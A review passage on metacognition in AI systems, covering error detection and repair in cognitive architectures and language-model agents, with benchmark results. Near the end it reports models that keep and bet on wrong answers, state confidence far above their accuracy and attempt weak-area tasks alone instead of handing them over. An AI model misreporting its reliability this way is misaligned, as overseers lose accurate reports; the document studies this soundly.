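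Takuya Mizukami argues that a machine does not necessarily need humanlike mental abilities if the practical aim is better output, such as fewer made-up answers. He suggests treating metacognition as something people attribute to machines, as some philosophers of technology do with moral agency. This view helps explain why people might reasonably describe the same program differently. It is less useful to an engineer predicting whether a program will still catch its errors in unfamiliar conditions, because that depends on the program's mechanism.

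### What matters for design

The dispute over whether a monkey shows "metacognition" when it chooses to decline a test is largely about the word. Carruthers recommends dropping the term in this debate and referring instead to executive and metarepresentational processes. Designers could adopt his terms without changing what they build.

A system can stop, retry or ask for help without any concept of belief or knowledge, provided that it has a reliable signal of trouble. A signal based on task features that went with failure in training may stop working when the tasks change. Designers should therefore test the signal on tasks that look easy but that the system fails, and on tasks that look hard but that it completes.

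Diagnosis usually requires a richer self-model, such as Meta-AQUA's representation of its reasoning steps and the ways they can fail.

If Carruthers's theory of self-knowledge applies to language models, training a model to explain the behaviour of other agents might improve its explanations of its own behaviour. The model would still be interpreting evidence, however, and could be wrong in the same ways as an outside observer. An engineer who needs to know what the model did would be safer recording its steps as they happen than asking it afterwards.

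## What to record, when to intervene and how to repair

An agent that records its own reasoning still has to find and correct the faults in that reasoning. Nolte and colleagues describe five phases in which cognitive architectures typically do this. In *modelling*, the system turns raw monitoring data into a description of its reasoning. In *diagnosis*, it searches this description for errors and wasted effort. In *pinpointing*, it looks for the cause. In *strategising*, it chooses a remedy, and in *repair* it carries the remedy out.

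Some systems merge phases or skip them. The counter that interrupted Jev in the tomato case went straight from diagnosis to a fixed repair, without identifying why Jev was repeating itself. Designers face the same choices whichever theory of metacognition they prefer, although training may determine some of them in a neural network.

### Modelling: what to keep

About 56% of the reviewed architectures record their reasoning in symbols, such as a statement that the program drew a certain inference. About 22% attach numbers to the symbols. Only D20 (about 3%) uses numbers alone, storing its internal states, the changes between them and the rewards it received. The papers on the remaining systems don't give enough information to tell.

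Symbols are easier to compare with a known failure or explain to a person, while numbers can capture gradual changes, such as falling confidence. A record that mixes them has some of the advantages of both. CLARION stores its confidence alongside each solution, and ArmarX, an architecture for robots, links recorded facts to the sensor data behind them.

Designers also have to decide how much detail to keep. Soar can store a snapshot of its working memory in every processing cycle, or only in cycles when it acts on the outside world. It saves space by storing only what changed since the previous snapshot. A Soar agent can retrieve the latest snapshot that resembles its current situation, then step through the ones that followed to see what it did next and avoid repeating a mistake.

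Automatic recording is useful because nobody has to predict which details will matter. When the refrigerator robot closed the door after each item, nothing marked the action as a mistake, but the robot needed a record of it later. According to *Knowledge Management in the Companion Cognitive Architecture* (2024), the Companion architecture must instead store episodes deliberately, with separate arrangements for each domain.

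Metacat, the program that solves letter analogies, keeps a much more selective record. One of its problems asks what "xyz" should change to if "abc" changes to "abd". Many small programs called codelets work on the problem in parallel, noticing similarities between letters and proposing rules. *Metacat* (Marshall, 2002) describes a run in which 1,558 codelets ran but the program recorded only 12 events. These include the discovery of a rule and two "snags", where the program tried to replace z with the next letter of the alphabet. Metacat keeps this record only while it works on the problem. When it finds an answer, it stores a summary of the main ideas behind the answer.

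Metacat records only the events it judges important. With only a dozen events to search, it can easily detect that it has hit the same snag twice. But if a minor event caused the failure, the record won't contain it. Nolte and colleagues found little information about how Metacat judges importance.

An agent can save space without discarding whole events. H13, an architecture designed to run for long periods, replaces specific items with general categories, such as "3.0" with "number" or "chair" with "physical object". One stored pattern then covers many events, and H13 can delete patterns that stop being useful. However, the generalisation may hide a fault that affects only one kind of chair. CRAM's designers instead build large events out of smaller ones, so that a system could examine a conversation as a whole or message by message.

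The record can be an ordered list or a graph that shows what caused what. A list is easy to store, and it is often enough when a system does one thing at a time, because each step usually leads to the next. When several processes run at once, neighbouring entries may be unrelated, so the designers of CRAM and of Funk2, the programming language behind SALS, argue for causal graphs. These graphs make it easier to trace a failure to its source, but the system has to identify the causal links correctly as it runs.

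### Whose words should the record use?

Nolte and colleagues distinguish three kinds of label for recorded events. Metacat mostly uses labels specific to its *domain*, such as "Change letter-category of rightmost letter to successor". Soar uses the names of its operators, which are specific to the *system*. Meta-AQUA borrows terms from *human psychology*, such as "Memory Retrieval" and "Infer". Domain labels are precise but useless for a different task, and system labels may mean little to anyone who did not build the system.

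Hobbs and Gordon (2005), in *Toward a Large-scale Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology for Metacognition*, made the case for human terms. They proposed turning commonsense psychology, the everyday ideas with which people explain each other's minds, into a formal theory that machines could use to reason about themselves. In 2011, Gordon and colleagues gave three arguments for this approach, which Nolte and colleagues summarise:

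- People already describe AI agents in human terms. An agent whose self-model used the same terms would be easier to predict, control and work with.
- Designers could build on existing psychological theories instead of inventing new ones.
- Concepts such as memory and attention apply to many kinds of reasoning, so different systems could share self-models and the methods that use them.

The only evidence Nolte and colleagues offer for the third argument is one anecdotal example, MIDCA's adoption of Meta-AQUA's approach. Human terms can also mislead. An engineer who reads that a program "forgot" something may assume the memory has faded, when the program actually filed it under the wrong label. CRAM's scheme reduces this risk by linking each human term to the software component that did the work.

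### Diagnosis: when to intervene

A full investigation after every step would take too much computation, so a system needs an easily computed signal that something may be wrong. Psychologists call such signals *metacognitive cues*, such as a feeling that an answer is right or surprise at an unexpected result. Shakarian identifies four kinds of cue in recent AI research: error predictors, disagreement between models, critics and consistency checks. Older architectures mostly rely on fixed failure patterns or on departures from normal behaviour.

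| Trigger | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed failure pattern | Compares the record with faults described in advance | Misses faults that nobody described |
| Departure from normal | Learns what usually happens and reports exceptions | Harmless novelty can look like a fault |
| Error predictor | Uses a second model trained to recognise the first one's mistakes | New mistakes may not resemble those in training |
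| Disagreement | Compares the answers of several models | Misses mistakes that the models share |
| Critic | Uses a model to review the work and explain its faults in words | The criticism may itself be wrong |
| Consistency check | Tests the output against rules or requirements | Misses wrong answers that break no rule |

The fixed pattern that Metacat looks for is a series of similar snags. Its predecessor, Copycat, kept no record of its actions and sometimes tried to find the letter after z thirty or forty times before it happened to try another approach. Metacat records which ideas were most active at each snag, and it becomes more likely to intervene as similar snags accumulate. It records failures directly, whereas most architectures have to infer them from the rest of the record.

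A system that learns what is normal can detect faults its designers did not anticipate. CARINA, for example, learns how long each of its processes usually takes and investigates when a duration is unusual. But a process may be slow because the problem is hard, so this trigger works best when false alarms do little harm.

Disagreement between models is more informative when a system learns which disagreements indicate errors. Lee and colleagues, whose work Shakarian describes, trained many neural networks for the same task, then learned rules for when a different answer from a particular network means the main one is wrong. Critics can flag errors, and their comments can also guide the correction. One critic, Critic-V, learned from examples of reasoning that had been deliberately made worse.

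Consistency checks may be the most reliable when conditions change. *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* (Shakarian, Simari and Bastian, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that labels a car both "Toyota" and "US", in a scheme where Toyotas belong under "Japan". These labels contradict each other in any weather and with any camera, but the contradiction does not show which label is wrong.

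A designer can combine several triggers. *Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics in Large Language Models* (Yang, Cornelio and colleagues, 2025) combines them in EDCIM, which turns word problems into equations. A small language model, Phi-3, attempts each problem ten times. EDCIM flags a possible error if the equations have no solution, if their structure resembles that of earlier mistakes, or if the ten attempts differ in suspicious ways. An expert wrote the list of possible warning signs, and EDCIM learned from about 100 solved problems which ones to use.

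### Why accurate detection may not improve accuracy

An error detector can be right most of the time and still not help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier has to identify the make of 1,000 cars. For 900 of them there is no warning sign, and it gets 855 (95%) right. It labels the other 100 "Toyota" although a warning sign is present. Only 20 of these are Toyotas, and the rest are split equally between five other makes, 16 each. The classifier therefore gets 875 cars right, or 87.5%. The warning is correct for 80 of the 100 "Toyota" labels, but changing them all to any one of the other makes would get only 16 right instead of 20.

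A detector that flags those 100 labels as errors is correct 80% of the time. But "Toyota" is still the best single guess for the flagged cars. If the system relabels them all "Dodge", it will get 16 right instead of 20, and its accuracy will fall to 87.1%.

Withdrawing the 100 labels has a different drawback. The system now identifies only 855 cars correctly instead of 875, though its answers are more trustworthy because 95% of the remaining labels are right. Withdrawing labels is worthwhile if a wrong label is worse than none, but not if the task is to identify as many cars as possible.

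Shakarian and colleagues prove general results of both kinds. Withdrawing a label under a warning condition raises its *precision*, the share of its uses that are correct, exactly when errors are more common under that condition than on average. Withdrawing a label can never raise *recall*, the share of true cases that the system finds. Relabelling flagged items can't raise the new label's precision unless those items belong to the new class more often than the items that already have that label.

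That theorem concerns one label, so it does not rule out a gain in overall accuracy. Relabelling raises overall accuracy when the new labels are right more often than the old ones. If 30 of the flagged cars had been Dodges, relabelling the flagged cars would have raised accuracy to 88.5%, while making the label "Dodge" less reliable.

Better answers usually require new information. If a second classifier correctly identified 75 of the 100 flagged cars, total accuracy would rise to 93%. The same detector would now trigger a useful repair.

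EDCIM's results follow the same logic. On DRAW-1K, a set of algebra problems, its detector had a precision of 48.8%, and its final accuracy was 87.7% with the more powerful GPT-4o making the corrections. Phi-3 alone solved 75.2%. For every 1,000 problems, the detector caught about 187 of Phi-3's 248 wrong answers but also flagged about 196 right ones. In a run with a different sensitivity setting, GPT-4o fixed 75.7% of the flagged errors and spoiled 7.5% of the flagged right answers. At those rates, it would fix about 142 answers and spoil about 15, for a total of about 879 right answers, close to the reported 87.7%.

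A version of the detector with fewer rules had a higher precision, 76.1%, but it caught only 60.2% of the errors instead of 74.7%, and final accuracy fell to 86.0%. It also called GPT-4o for about half as many problems. A designer should set a detector's sensitivity according to how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed error.

GPT-4o working alone reached 91.6%, compared with EDCIM's 87.7%. EDCIM's advantage is that it called GPT-4o for only 38.3% of the problems, although running Phi-3 ten times per problem offsets part of the saving. Even with a perfect detector, which flagged every error and nothing else, the result was only 93.4%, because GPT-4o could not fix every error.

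The system scored 78.8% when Phi-3 corrected its own equations, and 81.9% when a vote picked the most common solvable answer from Phi-3's ten attempts. On a second set of problems, GSM-8K, correction scored 66.2% and voting 61.7%, so a model can sometimes use feedback to improve its own work.

### Pinpointing: what to blame

The cause of a bad decision is easiest to find if the agent has recorded its reasons for the decision. FORR stores how much each of its rules of thumb contributed to a decision, and can use this record to adjust the weight it gives each rule. Meta-AQUA's failure patterns contain pointers to the probable causes. CARINA may reuse an explanation from an earlier anomaly, which is quicker than analysing the record again but risky if the new fault only looks like the old one.

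Many systems identify only a symptom. EDCIM gives the correcting model the warning sign that appeared, such as too many equations, and a suggestion to use fewer. A complicated problem may need many equations, in which case the advice is wrong. Still, the feedback seems to help a little. In a separate set of runs on DRAW-1K, accuracy was 85.7% with all the feedback and 83.7% when the correcting model received only a fixed example.

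Metacat treats the ideas that were most active when it failed as the likely cause of the failure. It suppresses them by setting their activation, which ranges from −100 to 100, to a strongly negative level. Codelets then become less likely to build on them. In the "xyz" problem, Metacat suppresses the idea that letters in the same position correspond, so that a goes with x and c with z. The program may then match a with z instead and find the mirror-image answer "wyz". Metacat lifts the suppression once activity has settled, so an idea suppressed by mistake can return.

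This method can also misidentify the cause of a failure. Marshall describes a run in which "eqe" changes to "qeq" and Metacat has to change "abbbc" in the same way. It found one rule that swaps the letters and another that names the new letter for each position. Metacat preferred the swap because it was more abstract, but "abbbc" has three different letters, and it is unclear how to swap them. After hitting snags repeatedly for about 3,000 steps, the program suppressed an idea about which objects correspond, but kept the swap rule. It next suppressed two opposing ideas at once, which left it unable to build anything new. It eventually stopped, although the other rule would have given it the answer "qeeeq". Metacat had correctly detected that it was repeating itself, but the ideas it suppressed were not the main cause of the failure, only present when it happened.

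### Strategising and repair: from a retry to retraining

A system can choose a remedy by calculating expected benefits, as the Metacognitive Loop does, or by relying on its record of what has worked. ACT-R can merge all its memories of using a strategy into one "blended episode" that represents the strategy's average success. This average is quick to consult, but it may not reveal that the strategy has recently stopped working.

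*Retrying* is the simplest repair and suits failures caused by chance. Copycat makes many random choices, so another attempt can succeed, though slowly. A program that always makes the same choice in the same situation will fail again.

*Switching method* helps when the current approach is at fault and the system has a good alternative. The system also needs a way to recognise when switching isn't working. Metacat records its own interventions as events, so the process that detects repeated snags can also detect repeated, failed attempts to suppress the faulty approach. Metacat then gives up, which limits wasted effort without a separate meta-meta-level.

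*Asking for help* brings in new information from a person or a stronger model. It can solve problems beyond the agent's ability, but it takes the helper's time, and an agent that has to ask a person is less autonomous.

*Changing stored knowledge* can prevent a failure from recurring. SCADS, a model of how young children learn to add, experiments even when nothing has gone wrong. In 5% of runs it slightly rearranges the steps of its procedure, and it adds the variation to its repertoire if it is consistently more efficient. Nolte and colleagues expect many variations to be slow or wrong, so SCADS probably gives some worse answers in the process of finding better methods.

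*Retraining* changes the model that made the mistake. Shakarian and colleagues review work by Kricheli and colleagues, who learned rules for detecting a classifier's errors and then retrained the classifier with those rules as constraints, which improved its performance. Retraining can reduce the need for later corrections, but it takes more computation than a retry and may build a mistaken rule into the model.

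Some designers limit what the meta-level may change, because lasting repairs can also do lasting damage. In *AI Training Manager* (Rao and Advani, 2026), a language model supervises the training of another model. It reads measurements from the training run and can adjust settings such as the learning rate, but it can't edit the trained model's weights or goal. Each setting has a permitted range and a maximum change per step, and a fixed program rejects proposals that break these limits. The supervisor can always choose to do nothing.

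In experiments with a simulated robot, the supervisor could also restore an earlier saved version of the robot's controller after a sustained decline. This left the current training settings in place, so it did not bring back settings that may have caused the decline. The supervisor also records what it expects each change to achieve and later receives the measured result. It improved runs that Rao and Advani had deliberately set up to go wrong, but it can still make bad decisions, and the limits only reduce the resulting damage.

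### The same choices in language-model agents

A language-model agent can keep its full history, a summary or a set of *reflection notes*. A reflection note is a short text, such as "check that the folder exists before saving the file", that the agent writes after a failed attempt and reads before the next one. It is a selective record in human terms, and it also changes the agent's stored knowledge, so one note can cover several phases of the cycle.

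Like Metacat's record, a note leaves out most of what happened. The model writes it afterwards and may attribute a failure to the wrong step. Keeping the original list of tool calls and results lets the agent or an engineer check the note against it. Discarding the list can bring back the problem the notes are meant to solve, as happened when summaries replaced the full history of Chen and colleagues' looping agent.

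A critic can both diagnose an error and locate it, and the designer must decide how often to use one. Yang and colleagues compare EDCIM with CRITIC, a method that treats every answer as potentially wrong. On DRAW-1K, CRITIC reached 91.4% with GPT-4o revising all of Phi-3's answers, while EDCIM reached about 86–88% and sent GPT-4o just over a third of them. Reviewing every answer makes sense when errors have serious consequences and reviews take few resources.

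Reflection can also make matters worse. Liu and colleagues cite several studies in which prompting a model to reflect improved its reasoning, but they also cite Lu and colleagues, who found that reasoning models reinforced their own errors through flawed reflection. If an agent saves such an error in its memory, it can affect every later attempt. The agent could use a safeguard from the training supervisor by storing each note with the improvement it should bring, then deleting the note if that improvement doesn't appear after a few attempts.

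## Evidence from cognitive architectures

Developers of cognitive architectures have rarely measured how much these methods help. The usual test is an *ablation*, which compares a system with a copy that lacks one of its parts. Nolte and colleagues found quantitative ablations of stored metacognitive experiences for only six of the 35 architectures in their review. Nobody had compared one architecture's method with another's.

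| Architecture | Task | Part removed for comparison | Result with the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT-R | Solving problems | Learning from stored episodes | Usually worse, but better on randomised or smaller problems |
| AML11 | Designing gas-treatment plants | Learning from its own reasoning failures | Fewer poor designs |
| BICA | Finding a way through a simulated space | Metacognitive mental states | Better |
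| CARINA | Recommending study materials | Record of memory events | 98% valid recommendations, compared with 71% |
| Meta-AQUA | Understanding stories | Goals for learning | Significantly better |
| MIDCA | Planning, including plant care on a small board | Use of its reasoning trace | Better |

Five of the six architectures did better with the extra part. These results may not be typical of the other architectures, because developers who find no benefit have less reason to publish.

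### What the six tests compared

The most detailed results come from AML11, an addition to a program that helps engineers design equipment for cleaning industrial gases. The program uses *case-based reasoning*, meaning it looks up similar past designs and adapts them. *Using Introspective Reasoning to Improve CBR System Performance* (Arcos, Mülâyim and Leake, 2008) describes how AML11 learns from the program's mistakes. AML11 compares the program's confidence in a design with the design's quality, judged from the engineer's final version. It treats looking up the wrong cases as the likely cause of a mistake if confidence was high but quality was low, and the adaptation as the likely cause if the two differ only slightly. It then proposes changes to the program's reasoning, solves the problem again with each change, and keeps the changes that improve the answer.

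Arcos and colleagues used 510 real problems involving hydrogen sulphide, a toxic gas. The program started with 300 of them as past cases and solved the other 210 in the order they had arisen. Storing each new solution did not reduce the number of poor designs. That number fell by about 37%, a statistically significant drop, when the addition could change how the program looked up cases. When it could change both the lookup and the adaptation, the program produced 15.6% more high-quality designs, but this increase was not significant. Overall, 12% of the designs improved and none got worse.

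Testing each change before keeping it seems to have mattered. The addition's proposed fixes for failures were usually unhelpful, and only 23 of the 102 passed. Without the test, the addition would have altered the program's reasoning more than four times as often.

CARINA's developers tested a tutoring system that recommends study materials. Over several sessions, they made more and more of the materials unavailable. In one comparison, 98% of the recommendations were valid when the tutor kept a record of its memory events, and 71% when it did not. But a tutor that simply checked whether each item was available before recommending it might have done as well.

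Cox and Ram report that the Meta-AQUA program did significantly better when it set learning goals and planned how to reach them than in a "reflexive" mode without such goals. This supports planning what to learn after a failure, but it does not measure the value of the reasoning trace, because both versions could use the trace to find the cause of the failure.

In *Assessing the role of metacognition in GMU BICA*, Kalish, Samsonovich and colleagues (2010) studied BICA using a virtual robot that had to learn its way around. The robot imagined sequences of movements, and a metacognitive mental state made it more likely to continue the sequences that brought it closer to its goal. Many ordinary planning programs search in a similar way, so the improvement may come from better planning. Whether it is evidence for metacognition depends on whether controlling a search counts as metacognition.

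MIDCA's developers did not complete its metacognitive cycle until 2021. Earlier versions could detect that their reasoning had not gone as expected, and the 2021 version added the steps that explain and correct such failures. In one test, it had to look after plants on a 10-by-10 board of tiles.

ACT-R is the exception. According to Nolte and colleagues, learning from stored episodes generally made ACT-R worse at a problem-solving task, but better when the problems were randomised or made smaller. Stored experience may have helped only where ACT-R's usual method did not fit. Nolte and colleagues attribute this result to Reitter and Lebiere's *Social Cognition* (2012), but its abstract describes a different experiment, so the finding warrants some caution.

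Reitter and Lebiere describe an experiment in which groups of agents shared information in a foraging game while conditions changed. The agents gradually forgot old facts and filtered the messages they passed on. Groups that adjusted their communication did best when they forgot at about the rate people do, while the other groups benefited from forgetting faster. So agents can cope with change partly by forgetting old information, without examining their own reasoning. A test of metacognition in changing conditions should compare it with this simpler method.

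### Learning agents whose rewards change

Anderson, Oates and colleagues (2006) ran the most direct test of adaptability, which is not among the six, in *The metacognitive loop I*. They trained agents in a simulated 8 by 8 grid with rewards in two opposite corners, changed the rewards without warning and measured how well the agents recovered. Each agent made 10,000 moves before the change and 10,000 after. The researchers tried 22 different changes, 20 times each.

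The basic agent used Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-term value, Q(s, a), of taking action a in square s. After each move, the agent updates its estimate:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × value of the best action in the next square − old Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward the agent just received, α is how fast it learns (0.5 in the experiment) and γ is how much it values later rewards (0.9). Suppose an action with an estimated value of 4 brings no immediate reward but leads to a square where the best action has an estimated value of 10. The new estimate is 4 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 10 − 4) = 6.5. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but 5% of the time it moves at random to explore.

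A Q-learner can adjust to new rewards without a monitor, but it may do so slowly. If a good corner turns bad, the agent will keep heading there from distant squares until the lower value has spread back to its estimates for those squares. The agent can also be slow to discover that a bad corner has turned good, because it has learned to avoid that corner. Even from an adjacent square, it will enter the corner through random exploration only about once in 80 moves.

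Anderson and colleagues rated each change from 0 to 8 according to how many squares required a new direction and whether a reward became positive or negative. They rated swapping rewards of 19 and 21 as 0, and swapping −10 and 10 as 8. The basic agent did worse after larger changes, with a correlation of −0.85.

They then added several versions of the Metacognitive Loop, each of which responded after detecting three anomalies:

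- The *simple* monitor looked only for unexpected rewards. After three in a row, it discarded everything the agent had learned and started again.
- The *sensitive* monitor also responded if rewards took three times as long as expected to reach, or if the average reward fell to 85% of what it expected.
- Two *exploring* versions used the sensitive monitor's signals but kept what the agent had learned. They made 80% of its moves random, either for 2,000 moves or with a gradual return to 5% over that period.
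- The *sophisticated* monitor estimated how serious the anomalies were. It started again if they were serious and otherwise increased exploration for a while. It then waited 2,000 moves before responding to anything else.

The table gives the average reward as a share of the best possible average, so 1 would be perfect.

| Agent | All moves after the change | Last 2,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Q-learner | 0.530 | 0.60 |
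| Simple monitor | 0.545 | Not reported |
| Sensitive monitor | 0.546 | 0.64 |
| Exploring, steady | 0.510 | 0.70 |
| Exploring, gradual return | 0.526 | 0.66 |
| Sophisticated monitor | 0.567 | Not reported |

The simple monitor helped considerably after large changes but did slightly worse than the basic agent after small ones, because it discarded knowledge that was still useful. Its small overall advantage therefore depends on the experiment's mix of changes. With mostly small changes, it could have done worse overall than the basic agent. The sensitive monitor detected large changes sooner but also overreacted to minor problems, and in some runs it discarded the agent's knowledge three or four times.

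The sophisticated monitor did at least as well as the basic agent after changes of every size, but worse than the sensitive monitor after some large ones. An agent that avoids a corner has little evidence of what has changed there, so the monitor sometimes underestimated the change and explored when it should have started again.

Exploration has a delayed benefit. The agent with the longest period of heavy exploration had the lowest average over all 10,000 moves but the highest over the last 2,000. It would probably have had the highest overall average if the new rewards had lasted longer, and would probably have fallen further behind if they had soon changed again.

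These results support the claim that an agent adapts better when it matches its response to the seriousness of a problem. The size of the benefit is less certain, because Anderson and colleagues designed the sophisticated monitor after seeing how the others performed, then tested it on the same changes. The monitor's rules and the researchers' rating of the changes both give extra weight to rewards that switch between positive and negative. The monitor's advantage of 0.037 over the basic agent might therefore shrink with unfamiliar kinds of change. The researchers expect similar benefits for two other learning methods, but only because those methods had similar trouble recovering without a monitor.

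It is also unclear whether this experiment involved metacognition. The monitors tracked the rewards an agent received, not how it chose its moves. Nolte and colleagues' definition excludes systems that observe only actions, and they left a later version of the Metacognitive Loop out of their review for that reason. The experiment is therefore better evidence for monitoring one's own performance than for recording one's reasoning.

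*Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (2026) applies a similar idea to unreliable feedback. Its agent reduces, suspends or resumes its learning depending on how stable that learning seems. The experiments sometimes reversed the signal for whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. The agent recovered in similar ways whether the probability of reversal was moderate or high.

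When trouble arises, Anderson and colleagues' monitors make the agent learn again, while the newer agent learns less until the trouble passes. Relearning from false feedback would do harm, and so would failing to learn after a real change. An agent that may face both false feedback and real change therefore needs a way to tell them apart.

### When a system cannot work without the part

An ablation is easiest to interpret when the system still works without the removed part. A Q-learner can do its whole task without a monitor, so comparing its performance with and without one measures what the monitor adds. But some architectures stop working when their developers switch off metacognition. A large difference in performance then shows that the system depends on its metacognitive part, but not that this part is better than some other way of doing the same job.

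Nolte and colleagues use SCADS, the model of how young children learn to add, to illustrate the problem. SCADS uses traces of earlier attempts to find better procedures, so it probably couldn't learn without them. Comparing it with a version that can't learn would show little about whether traces are a good way to learn. Its developers instead checked whether it discovered the same strategies as children and whether it was more likely to find the simpler ones. It matched children in several respects. This supports it as a model of human learning but doesn't measure how much metacognition helps.

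One could also treat SCADS as a program for adding numbers efficiently. Its basic adding procedure works without metacognition, so an experimenter could compare that procedure with the complete system. The published results cover only the complete system, before and after learning. The "before" figure can't fairly stand in for the basic procedure because it includes the 5% of runs in which SCADS experiments with its steps.

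Suppose, with invented numbers, that the basic procedure always takes 10 seconds, an experiment takes 20 on average, and the system runs an experiment 5% of the time. Before learning, the complete system takes 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 20 = 10.5 seconds on average. If it takes 9 seconds after learning, metacognition has saved 1 second, because the basic procedure alone would have taken 10. Comparing the complete system before and after learning gives a saving of 1.5 seconds, but the extra 0.5 seconds is a delay that metacognition itself had caused.

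A fairer test would replace the part with another method that does the same job. For SCADS, this could be a learner that tries random variations and keeps the faster ones without storing a trace of each step. If it learned as well as SCADS, the trace would be unnecessary for learning, though it might still help people understand what the program did.

### Small domains and convenient baselines

Most of the architectures in the review have been tested only on games, puzzles, simple arithmetic or short stories. Nolte and colleagues found only one experiment aimed at the real world, in which the D20 architecture controlled a robot that played games about as complex as tic-tac-toe. They describe the test domains as bordering on toy problems. That description seems too harsh for AML11, whose test problems came from a program that engineers used every day, though the test covered only problems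 that shared one pollutant.

Anderson and colleagues defend their small grid by arguing that it makes the benefits of monitoring harder to demonstrate. They expect agents to have more trouble recovering in complex worlds, which would leave more room for a monitor to help. That is plausible, but diagnosis would also become harder. In the grid, the same action in the same square always brought the same reward until the researchers changed it. In a world with random variation, an unusual reward may not mean that anything has changed.

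Their own analysis explains why this matters. Leaving aside the computing time it takes, a monitor improves performance only if

D × V > F × I

where D is the number of real problems it detects, V is the average benefit of responding to one, F is the number of false alarms and I is the average loss from each. Suppose that a monitor detects 10 real problems and gains 30 points from each. With 10 false alarms that lose 10 points each, it gains 200 points overall. If random variation raises the number of false alarms to 40, it loses 100. Good results in a predictable world therefore do not establish that the same monitor would help in an unpredictable one.

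Developers also chose what to compare their systems with, usually a simpler version of the same system. Such a comparison can show that adding metacognition helped that system, but not that metacognition was the best addition or that the improved system was better than one with a different design. For example, Anderson and colleagues discuss another method, which detects when a familiar environment has returned and recalls what the agent learned there, but they did not test their monitors against it.

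Comparisons with people also don't isolate the effect of metacognition. Teachers graded answers to comprehension questions without knowing whose they were, and they scored ISAAC, the program that reads science fiction stories, about as high as human readers or higher. This is an impressive result for a program from 1997, but nobody measured how well ISAAC would have read without its record of its own thoughts.

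### Adaptability has more support than autonomy

The evidence for adaptability is limited but fairly direct. Anderson and colleagues changed the conditions partway through each run, and the better monitors improved recovery. CARINA's tutor also faced worsening conditions as its materials disappeared. AML11's results are better evidence of learning than of adaptability, because Arcos and colleagues found similar results when they repeated their test with the problems in ten random orders. If the benefit had come from keeping up with gradual changes in the engineers' work, the original order should have mattered more.

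There is much less evidence about autonomy, because none of the results above measures how often a person had to intervene. The Q-learners received no outside help with or without a monitor, so their scores can't show that monitoring reduced the need for it. AML11 made fewer poor designs, which should leave engineers with fewer to correct. But it needed their corrected designs to learn, and Arcos and colleagues also rely on engineers to recognise exceptional cases that should not change the system's reasoning.

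Anderson and colleagues describe a dialogue system that moves trains on request and raises a similar difficulty. If the original version sent the wrong train when a user asked for "the Boston train", and the user said "No" and repeated the request, it sent the same train again. With the Metacognitive Loop, the system detects the contradiction and picks another train at Boston, or asks for the train's name if there isn't one. It also asks the user to explain words it doesn't know. These responses make it more useful, but some of them depend on a person's help. To show that the system is more autonomous, the developers would need to measure whether users stepped in less often overall, and they don't report this.

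Anderson and colleagues also mention a failure in which more autonomy would clearly have helped. Mission control commanded a satellite to turn toward a distant star but forgot the command to turn back. The turn pointed the satellite's dish away from Earth, so it could not receive a correction. A satellite programmed to expect regular contact might have detected the loss of contact and turned back by itself. None of the experiments tested recovery in a situation like this, where nobody can help.

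## Evidence from agents built on language models

Experiments on language models are much larger than those on cognitive architectures, and a few record whether an agent should have asked for help. Researchers have used these experiments to test whether models act on what they monitor, and whether adding metacognition helps an agent more than using the same computation in a simpler way.

### Withdrawing wrong answers

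In the Metacognitive Monitoring Battery (April 2026), Cacioli tested 20 models on 524 items covering six abilities, such as learning, attention and social understanding. For each answer, the models chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it.

In the first five parts, eight of the models withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones, by an average of at least 15 percentage points, so some models do act on a signal related to their accuracy. But the signal varies between tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the largest average gap, had a gap of 93.0 points on the number tasks and only 8.3 on the learning tasks. Seventeen of the 20 models got all six trick questions wrong, yet kept and bet on every answer.

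The correlation between accuracy and withdrawal was 0.16, which is slightly positive. It is therefore safer to conclude that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it withdraws its mistakes than that the two rankings are largely inverted, as Cacioli describes them.

In the sixth part, models first choose whether to answer directly, ask for a hint or decline. Answering directly earns full credit if the answer is right, asking for a hint halves the credit, and declining earns a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each answered directly 98.6% of the time, and Cacioli concludes that they monitor their answers but do not regulate their choices in advance. The scoring may also explain these choices. Even if a hint guaranteed a right answer, the model would earn only 0.5, so it should answer directly whenever its chance of being right is better than even. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.910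 in this part, while Claude Haiku 4.5, which asked for hints 13.9% of the time, averaged 0.803. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had little to gain from hints, so its choices are weak evidence of poor regulation.

Each model saw each item only once, and the labels for different kinds of model depend heavily on the cut-offs. Moving the cut-offs by five percentage points would change the label of nine or ten of the 20 models.

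### Knowing a weakness and acting on it

Withdrawing an answer in a quiz has no further consequences. Wang (2026), in *MIRROR*, tested 16 models from eight laboratories in situations closer to an agent's work. The benchmark has four levels:

- *Self-knowledge*: can a model estimate its accuracy in each of eight subject areas?
- *Transfer*: does this knowledge affect its behaviour when a task needs the same skill without naming it?
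- *Combination*: can it predict its performance on tasks that combine two areas?
- *Self-regulation*: does it act on what it knows about itself?

Models did poorly above the first level. Transfer, measured by a correlation that could reach 1, was between 0.019 and 0.175. On combined tasks, every model's average confidence was above 73%, but none was right more than 54% of the time.

Wang also infers overconfidence from the "MIRROR gap", the absolute difference between a model's accuracy when it bets on its answers and its accuracy in ordinary replies. That inference is mistaken, because the gap doesn't show which accuracy is higher, and both figures measure accuracy, not confidence. The gap also did not predict how often models went wrong as agents once their accuracy was taken into account. The results on combined tasks are much better evidence of overconfidence.

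For the fourth level, Wang used 597 agent tasks, each with two parts from different subject areas. An area counts as weak if the model's accuracy there is below its own median. The main measure is the *confident failure rate*, the share of parts in weak areas that the model attempts alone and gets wrong.

| Condition | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| No information about its abilities | 60.0% |
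| Model sees its own scores | 60.5% |
| Model sees its scores and an instruction to act on them | 51.4% |
| Outside program enforces handovers based on the scores | 14.3% |

Showing models their scores made no significant difference. In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) treat this as a case of monitoring without control, in Nelson and Narens's terms. They argue that agents need a separate layer to monitor and regulate the whole run, but report no experiments of their own.

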